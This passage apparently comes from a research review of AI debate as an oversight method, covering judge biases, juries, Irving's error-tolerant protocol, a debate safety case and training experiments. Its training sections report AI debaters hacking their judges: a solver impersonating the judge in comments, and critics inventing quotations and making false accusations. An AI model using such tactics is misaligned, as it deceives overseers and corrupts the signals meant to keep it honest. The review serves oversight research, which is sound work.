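Votes on the website that published the mysteries suggest that difficulty is at most part of the explanation. Readers there, who saw the full stories, accused the culprit about five times as often as the innocent rival in the quarterback story and six times as often in the trophy story. In the other two, the culprit was only slightly ahead, so each pair had one easy story and one hard one. But an easy story can still produce a confusing debate, because the judge sees only the clues the debaters mention. The trophy mystery was the easiest for readers, yet only about half of the debate judges who explained their verdicts got it right.

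The AI models that screened the debates picked the second speaker in 15 of 24 verdicts on the four plain debates, while people picked the first speaker in 51 of 72. If the first speakers had better arguments, the models should have leaned toward them too. With only four debates, the comparison is weak, but it suggests people and AI models may respond differently to the same speaking order.

### Debaters arguing against their own stated views

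Most experiments treat the debater with the wrong answer as the liar, although a model might give that answer if asked directly. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) looked instead at whether debaters were defending views they had already expressed. They used questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. One is whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction.

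They asked four language models 300 such questions, five times each and then in different words, and kept the 145 on which every model's answer stayed the same. The models then debated one another, sometimes arguing for their own stated view and sometimes against it. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates, and there were no human judges.

All four debaters were more persuasive when they argued for their own stated view. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying convincingly is hard. But when they had a different model compare individual arguments by the same debater, it rated those against the debater's own view as clearer, more relevant and better supported. They suggest that defending a view one rejects takes more effort and produces more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, but they are unsure whether this applies to AI.

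A simpler explanation is that the judge and the debaters shared the same views. The judge chose the same answer to a given question in about 85 percent of debates, regardless of which model defended it. Language models trained in similar ways may well have similar views on moral questions. If so, a debater defending its own view was usually also defending the judge's, and could win with a weaker argument. Carro and colleagues measured the debaters' views beforehand but not the judge's. Testing only questions on which the judge and the debater disagreed would show whether any advantage remained.

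### The second speaker's advantage

The same study compared two debate formats. In a simultaneous debate, both debaters write their turns for each round before seeing the other's, so the researchers can show the turns to the judge in either order. In a sequential debate, the second debater reads the first one's turn before replying. Over three rounds, the second debater can answer all three of its opponent's turns, while the first can answer only two.

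Each pair of models produced 290 sequential debates. If speaking order had no effect and the two sides were equally strong, the second speaker should win about 145 of them, give or take 17. In five of the six pairs, the second speaker won far more.

But the second speaker may also have had the better side. The first speaker chose which answer to defend after reading a description of a judge whose opinions conflicted with the speaker's own stated view. It often chose the answer the described judge would like, and so argued against its own stated view. But the real judge had instructions to be objective and did not play that character, and debaters who argued against their stated view tended to lose. First speakers therefore often left the more successful answer to their opponents. The models took turns opening, which balanced out differences in their ability but not this difference between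 the sides.

Better evidence that AI judges favour the last speaker comes from balanced tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that Liu and colleagues ran in 2024. They also found that human users picked the closing side as the winner in 67.5 percent of 6,058 debates on debate.org. They suspect that voters favour the side that closes, but the speaking order was not randomly assigned, so the stronger debaters may have been more likely to close.

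| Debates | Judges | Side they favoured | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective stories | People | First | The stories in which the culprit's accuser spoke first were easier |
| debate.org | People | Last | Stronger debaters closed more often |
| debate.org, balanced sets | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Last | Remaining differences between the debates |
| Moral questions, sequential | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Second | The first speaker often chose the weaker side |

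### Why the order effects conflict

The votes on debate.org do not fit the simplest account, that people favour the first speaker and AI models the last. AI models can also give the first speaker an advantage. In *When Order Matters* (2026), several models answered a question in turn and the majority decided. The strongest model's influence on the result was 21 points greater when it spoke first than when it spoke last. That setting had no separate judge, so the first speaker was influencing the other voters, who saw its answer before giving their own.

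The chance to reply probably explains more. In the detective debates, neither side's accusation responded to the other's, and each side had one rebuttal to a planned accusation. The second speaker had the last word but could not use it to introduce new evidence, while the first speaker introduced the case to a judge who knew nothing about it. This format favors first impressions over replies. Sequential debates on moral questions favor replies, because the second speaker gets an extra one and the judge needs little introduction to the question. If so, both effects could be real, and the rules would determine which is stronger.

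Labels are another possible cause. The first speaker in the detective debates was always "Side A", so a preference for the first speaker looks the same as a preference for the letter A. AI judges have such letter preferences. GPT-3.5 preferred "B" to "A" in the 2024 tests, while *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* describes judges that chose A over B even after the researchers had swapped the arguments.

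An experiment could settle this by showing the same debates to people and AI judges in both speaking orders, with labels assigned independently of speaking order. The detective debates would suit this because their turns hardly depend on each other's wording. If people choose the first speaker 60 percent of the time, about 200 verdicts would give a four-in-five chance of detecting that preference, provided they came from many stories. If the preference disappeared, the gap between 63 and 41 percent would mostly reflect the choice of stories.

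Researchers can't swap the turns of a sequential debate, so they would need new debates to measure the value of the extra reply. They would assign the sides first, choose at random who opens, and let the second speaker see the opening turn in only half of the debates. If the second speaker had an advantage only in that half, it would come from the chance to reply.

An initial answer for human judges may already be available from a 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues. Their earlier results had made them wary of sequential debates, so they used simultaneous ones and prepared each in both orders. If enough people read each version, comparing the two would show whether the side they read first had an advantage when neither side had an extra reply.

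## What a swayable judge means for training and protocol design

A wrong verdict at a staged debate does little lasting harm, but training changes AI debaters in whatever direction wins more verdicts. Judges can make many mistakes without spoiling the training, provided the mistakes don't follow a pattern that a debater can learn.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a judge is right 60 percent of the time and errs at random. A debater wins 60 percent of the time when defending correct answers and 40 percent when defending wrong ones. After 500 debates of each kind, that 20-point gap is more than six times its standard error, so training will reliably push the debater toward correct answers even though about 400 of the 1,000 verdicts were wrong.

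Suppose the debater learns a way of presenting wrong answers that adds 8.6 points, the average shift that Liu and colleagues measured when they rewrote one side of a debate. If correct answers get no such help, the judge's accuracy falls from 60 to 51.4 percent. Correct answers then win only 2.8 points more often than wrong ones, and a developer would need about 50 times as many verdicts to detect the difference with the same certainty. If the advantage grows beyond 10 points, wrong answers win more often than correct ones, and more training makes the debater less honest.

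This example is deliberately one-sided. In the detective debates, rewriting helped whichever side received it. If both debaters learned the same technique and gained equally, the effects would cancel and the judge would again be right 60 percent of the time. The greater danger comes from techniques that help a false case more than a true one, such as using technical language to hide a weak step, which an honest debater often doesn't have.

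Testing the judge before training can miss such a weakness. A judge might be right 90 percent of the time, but only 30 percent of the time when the wrong side uses one particular trick. If untrained debaters happen to use it in 1 percent of debates, the judge's measured accuracy is 89.4 percent, and nobody is likely to notice a problem. But a debater with a wrong answer wins 70 percent of its debates with the trick and 10 percent without it, so training will make the trick more common. Once it appears in every debate, the judge is right only 30 percent of the time.

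The same selection affects any work that people grade. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that training AI systems for human approval concentrates their remaining mistakes among those reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose a model's reports contain 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90 percent of the obvious errors and 10 percent of the subtle ones. If training removes everything they catch, 9 errors of each kind remain. The reports are much better, but at the same catch rates, reviewers will catch only half of the remaining errors, down from 82 percent of the original ones.

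### Adding more judges

A jury that votes independently makes random errors less important. The table shows how often the majority is right.

| Each judge is right | Majority of 7 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 71% | 98% |
| 51.4% | 53% | 61% |
| 45% | 39% | 16% |

Juries amplify whichever side has the advantage. When each judge is right 60 percent of the time, a jury of seven is clearly more accurate than a single judge. When each is right 51.4 percent of the time, the jury adds less than two percentage points. Once presentation has pushed individual accuracy below 50 percent, a larger jury is wrong more often than a smaller one.

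These figures assume that the judges' errors are independent. Suppose instead that each judge is right 70 percent of the time on three-quarters of the questions and 30 percent of the time on the rest, where a common misconception favours the wrong answer. Average accuracy is still 60 percent. A jury of seven is right 69 percent of the time, nearly as often as before, but a jury of 101 reaches only 75 percent because it gets almost all of the misconception questions wrong. Debaters trained on its verdicts would benefit from steering debates toward those questions.

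Large juries can still help researchers find systematic errors. If judges were right 60 percent of the time on every question, 101 independent judges would reach a wrong majority on about 2 percent of questions. A much higher rate of wrong majorities would show that some questions or arguments mislead most people, and researchers could then study why.

AI judges share many of their mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested juries of three small language models that labeled answers as correct or incorrect. The best of ten juries was right 89.61 percent of the time, compared with 89.55 percent for the best single model. Three judges that were each right 88 percent of the time and made independent mistakes would have reached 96 percent.

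Voudouris, Witte and Akata examined this problem in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). A recursive protocol breaks a question into smaller ones until a judge can settle one of them. As Carro and colleagues summarise the argument, systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and a diverse jury might reduce the risk. Voudouris and colleagues also predict that a majority vote will preserve any bias most jurors share. They leave open how to use jurors' confidence, how diverse a jury should be, whether jurors should confer, and whether people and AI models should serve together.

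Carro and colleagues tested some of these ideas with AI judges instructed to hold a right or wrong general belief about the topic. Expanding the panels from three judges to seven did not significantly improve accuracy. When all the judges were copies of one model, discussion also favoured wrong answers. In panels of three, a lone judge with the right general belief gave up a correct answer 26 percent of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong belief adopted the correct answer 18 percent of the time.

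Panels that mixed models and personas reversed this pattern, with figures of 19 and 26 percent, though possibly by chance. Stronger evidence came from mixed panels of seven, whose accuracy rose from 58 to 64 percent during discussion. The experiment can't show whether the different models or the different personas helped. Its debaters also had to defend assigned statements, so it doesn't test the worst case that Voudouris and colleagues consider crucial, in which a debater can search for the claim the jury is most likely to get wrong.

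### Allowing for errors in unknown places

Another approach accepts that people will make some systematic errors and tries to prevent any argument from depending on them. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, assumes that human judges are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, ε, but that nobody knows which ones. If H is the human judge and μ is the distribution from which the questions come, the assumption is

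P(H is wrong about x) ≤ ε, for a question x drawn from μ

In Irving's protocol, one debater, Alice, tries to show that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob first chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of the questions in μ as ones people can't be trusted to answer. If the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the human answer with any answer. If Alice can win anyway, her case does not depend on a small set of human judgments that might be wrong.

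Suppose ε is 1 percent and Alice's case depends on how people read a certain kind of graph. If questions about such graphs make up 0.5 percent of μ, Bob can mark all of them and she loses. But she might also have a case that depends on simple arithmetic, which makes up 5 percent of μ. Bob can mark at most a fifth of those questions. Alice knows which ones he marked, so she can use the others if enough of them support her claim.

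Bob could not write out his rule for every possible question. Irving therefore suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start and asking it whether to reject each question as it comes up. The developer resets Cliff every time and tests it on random questions from μ to check that it doesn't reject too many. Irving acknowledges one difficulty, that Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance.

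The choice of μ is a more basic problem. People might be wrong about only 1 percent of the questions they normally face, but trained debaters could lead them to strange questions almost entirely within that 1 percent. Irving points out that a developer can observe which questions trained debaters raise and measure errors on those instead. But the assumption must then hold for questions that people rarely face, and the mix of questions can change as the debaters learn.

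Wei Dai, commenting on the proposal, asked how experiments could establish ε when many of the questions have no known answers. Irving replied that more people, expertise and time can sometimes produce better answers to compare against. Otherwise, he said, a developer could raise ε until the protocol began to prevent useful work, then lower it a little. Irving conceded that this option "isn't amazing". It would show how much error the protocol could allow for and still be useful, without measuring how much error people make.

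Dai also offered an analogy in which Alice wants to show that a computer program eventually stops, and she can consult an oracle that answers questions about programs. The questions relevant to her program are a tiny fraction of all such questions, so Bob can mark every one of them. A debate about an obscure protein could fail for the same reason. The protocol would then be safe but of little use, because Alice could not establish even true claims. Irving's reply dealt with setting ε and did not answer this objection, which is strongest when μ covers a wide range of ordinary questions.

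Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, objected that a single error rate leaves out most of what people know about human mistakes. People err more when they are tired, rushed or stressed, and manipulation can push their errors in a predictable direction. Irving's protocol covers only errors whose location is unknown, and Irving hopes other methods can deal with the rest. Research on fatigue and manipulation could supply those methods, so the objection shows that the proposal is incomplete but doesn't refute it.

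### The human-input assumption in the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out four things a developer would have to show before relying on debate to keep an AI research agent honest: that training had produced strong debaters, that debating well meant giving mostly correct answers, that this would remain true in use, and that the setting could tolerate a few mistakes.

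The second of these claims depends on good human input. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training, so they ask only for a limit on systematic error. They need two such limits because a model that imitates human judges decides most debates. One limit covers the difference between human judgments and the truth, and the other the difference between the model's judgments and the humans'. If people are systematically wrong on 3 percent of questions and the model departs from them on another 2 percent, up to 5 percent of verdicts may be wrong in ways debaters can learn to exploit.

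Buhl and colleagues suggest trial debates as evidence that the human input is good, but they list several problems with this evidence. In mathematics, researchers can compare verdicts with known answers, but judges who do well there may do worse elsewhere. On questions without known answers, researchers can look for familiar biases but may miss unfamiliar ones. Nobody knows how low the systematic error must be. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the safety case to establish, and they don't think a developer could make a strong argument from their sketch yet.

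How well their plan for checking finished research works depends on whether judges' errors are independent or shared. The agent writes a report, and the developer uses it only if it passes several separate debates. If each debate has an independent 20 percent chance of approving a false report, only about 0.03 percent of false reports will pass five debates. But if a false report exploits a weakness that all the judges share, it may pass every time. Extra debates would then cost money and reject some sound reports without stopping the false one.

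To reduce the problem, Buhl and colleagues limit their sketch to AI research and exclude questions about values. They also suggest giving judges better tools, choosing the number and type of judges carefully, and letting debaters block kinds of claims that people tend to misjudge. But AI research still involves questions that are hard to check, such as how far a result will generalise. Bowkis and colleagues add that a safety assessment must combine many pieces of evidence that may share the same flaw, and that debate does not yet have a good way to do this.

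### Training against AI judges

Until recently, most experiments tested debates between models that had never been trained on the judge's verdicts. In 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first gain in judges' accuracy from such training. The most informative later experiment is in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge supplies the reward. Reward hacking means getting high rewards without doing the task well, and it includes judge hacking.

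The model, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family, learned to solve competition-style mathematics problems. In the ordinary version, a weaker model read each solution and judged whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, a second copy of the solver first wrote a critique arguing that the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the remaining share. The solver and critic trained together, while the judge stayed the same. Accuracy was measured against an answer key, which did not affect the rewards in either version.

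Without a critic, the solver's rewards rose while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and about 90 percent of its solutions contained them 30 percent of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver did not insert these comments and kept most of its gains, and the judge's verdicts remained closely related to the truth for much longer.

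Peak accuracy improved less. It was 72.6 percent without a critic, 74.7 percent with one, and 77.3 percent when the researchers trained directly on the answer key. Debate therefore recovered about 45 percent of the difference between training without a critic and training on the key. Maintaining accuracy as training continues matters more in practice than raising the peak, since a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop.

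Debate worked only after the researchers restricted the critic. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer replies and soon won nearly every debate, because the judge mistook length for quality. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads to hacking the judge by default, unless developers impose some restriction like this one. However, word limits can keep the critic from explaining a subtle mathematical error, which can take more than 150 words.

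The models' instructions made little difference once they conflicted with the rewards. Critics told to confirm correct solutions and attack only serious flaws became as adversarial as the others. Solvers told to give wrong answers eventually solved the problems properly, because correct solutions won more often. A developer therefore can't rely on telling debaters to be honest if the judge rewards something else.

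The researchers also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic then invented quotations, made false accusations and put claims in capital letters, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply made the verdicts more accurate, and training made the solver nearly as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and no reply. However, the debaters' arguments did not become more honest, and the solver also used capitals and accusations in its replies.

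Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker AI judge. In that experiment, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and judge hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model could already solve most of the problems, so it had less left to learn about mathematics. The two experiments also used different models and limits, so it is uncertain why their results differed.

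Wells and colleagues' results show that a solver can improve while the verdicts get worse. Suppose the critic wins 90 percent of debates against wrong solutions and 70 percent against correct ones. The judge rejects most correct solutions, but the solver still triples its chance of winning by being correct, from 10 to 30 percent. This may be acceptable if the developer wants only the solver, but not if people will also rely on the verdicts or the critic's objections.

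### When a critic helps the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested, without training any debaters, whether a critic would help a weaker AI judge give more accurate rewards on programming and logic problems. The critic could agree or disagree with the proposed solution, so nobody had to defend an assigned answer.

Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models and made no clear difference in the other two. The score gave equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. In the three pairs where debate helped, the judge approved wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, without rejecting many more correct ones. That is especially useful for training, because approving a wrong solution teaches the model to repeat it, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

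Elasky and colleagues found that the critic had to be better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and that the judge had to check the critic's objections instead of repeating them. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked solutions much less often once it had a critique to read. With only five pairs, the researchers could not separate these two conditions or rule out that more capable models simply do better. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a June 2026 update, added mathematics problems and described the condition as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

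Further replies brought no measurable benefit in their experiments, unlike in Kenton's training runs with the weakened judge. A reply may become more useful once training has taught the critic to make false objections. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this kind of pressure without training by generating many solutions and selecting those the judge scored highest. Selecting from more solutions made programming answers more convincing but less accurate when the judge read them without a critic's objections. Adding a critic prevented this drop in accuracy. A reply to the critic helped further on programming and logic puzzles but reduced accuracy on formal mathematical proofs.

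Selecting the most persuasive critiques made almost no difference to accuracy, which suggests that an untrained critic might be enough. But in early runs by Kenton and colleagues, critics that did not train alongside the solver did no better than having no critic. The findings may differ because Arcadia's main results came from selecting the best of ten samples, while a long training run gives the solver many more chances to find arguments that a fixed critic misses. Kenton and colleagues mention their fixed-critic runs only briefly, though, and Arcadia's main results cover 28 questions.

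All the judges in these experiments were AI models, and the tasks had answers that software could check. People would probably notice a solution written as if it came from the judge, but they may be as vulnerable as the models to long replies or confident false objections. The training results are better evidence of how debaters discover a judge's weaknesses than of which weaknesses human judges have.

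### Protocol choices

Several design choices can remove particular weaknesses or prevent debaters from exploiting them. Researchers have tested few of these choices separately, and even fewer under training.

| Choice | Weakness it addresses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous text | Judges respond to looks, voices and crowds | Tested in election debates; apparently not compared directly in AI debate |
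| Equal length | Judges mistake length for quality | Word limits stopped an AI critic from dominating in training |
| Simultaneous turns and swapped order | One side gains from its position or an extra reply | Common in experiments; benefit for human judges not yet isolated |
| Neutral question wording | Judges misread negatives or vague terms | Apparently untested in AI debate |
| Checked quotations | Debaters invent evidence | Used in the most successful human experiments; effect not isolated |
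| Recorded prior beliefs | Researchers mistake prior knowledge for an effect of debate | Used in experiments on science and COVID-19 |
| Scoring by correctness, not movement | A popular correct answer has little room to gain | Supported by arithmetic, without a direct test |
| Independent voting | Jurors conform to the majority | AI panels did worse when they had to agree |
| Confidence thresholds | Uncertain verdicts add errors | Helped with ordinary debates; untested under training |
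| Audits with known answers | Judge hacking goes unnoticed | Revealed hacking in mathematics training |

Randomly swapping the order turns a systematic error into a random one. Suppose the side that a judge reads first gains 10 percentage points. An honest debater that would otherwise win 60 percent of the time wins 70 percent when read first and 50 percent when read second. If the developer chooses the order at random, the average is 60 percent, and neither debater can learn to exploit the advantage. Individual verdicts are still biased, but the bias averages out over training.

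The swap is clean only in simultaneous debates, such as those in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. In a sequential debate, a critic with the final turn could pretend to agree at first, then attack when nobody can reply. Simultaneous turns prevent that but leave both sides' last statements unanswered, so a ban on new arguments at the end would still help.

Wording needs care for a similar reason, even when judges choose between two stated answers. Carro and colleagues matched their true and false statements in length and detail so that neither looked more informative. A developer could also check whether wording affects verdicts by giving the same debate to different judges with differently worded questions.

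The developer can't remove the effect of a debater's style by randomising it, because the debater chooses the style. Equal word limits help, but they don't always give both sides an equal chance. If a false claim takes 20 words and refuting it takes 60, a dishonest debater can make five claims in 100 words while its opponent fully answers only one. Gavin Schmidt made much the same complaint after the 2007 debate on global warming. A protocol can reduce this advantage by letting the honest debater choose one disputed claim and making the result depend on that claim.

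Checking quotations against their source would have exposed some of the tricks in Kenton's experiment, where the critic invented quotations from a solution that software could easily search. An accurate quotation can still mislead without its context, but letting the opponent quote the surrounding text deals with that. It doesn't help with questions that have no source both sides accept.

Recording the judge's prior belief shows whether the debate changed anything. The developer should not share this belief with the debaters, because they could use it to flatter the judge. Carro and colleagues withheld it from their debaters. The developer also should not reward debaters for the change itself. If a judge starts 80 percent sure of the correct answer and ends 75 percent sure, the dishonest debater would win under the swing rule because it gained 5 points. A reward based on the final verdict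 would still favour the correct answer. When the answer is known, the developer can score the judge's final probability against it. When it is unknown, the reward has to come from the verdict, so the reward's quality depends on how well judges do on questions that someone can check.

Judges should vote before they see anyone else's opinion. When Carro and colleagues made panels of three identical AI judges reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent. Discussion helped mixed panels, though, so a developer could collect independent votes first and test whether discussion improves them. Keeping the original votes would also show whether judges had learned something or merely given in to the majority.

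A confidence threshold, which discards uncertain verdicts, would have helped in ordinary debates but not in the rewritten detective debates. If training rewards debaters only when the verdict is confident, they will also learn to make judges confident. A developer should check the accuracy of confident verdicts repeatedly during training and stop using the threshold if confidence no longer predicts accuracy.

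In an audit, the developer mixes in questions with known answers, hides those answers from the debaters and judges, and compares the verdicts with the truth. For AI judges, Elasky and colleagues propose asking beforehand whether the critic recognises errors better than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's objections. An audit before training is not enough, because a trick that appears in 1 percent of debates at first can become common later.

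If a judge's accuracy was 60 percent before training, about 260 verdicts on separate questions would give a developer a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall to 51.4 percent. The questions would have to resemble real ones closely enough that debaters could not tell they were being audited and behave better only then. They should also include specialised questions that take experts considerable time and effort to answer, because otherwise the audit would mainly test judges on questions that don't require AI debate.
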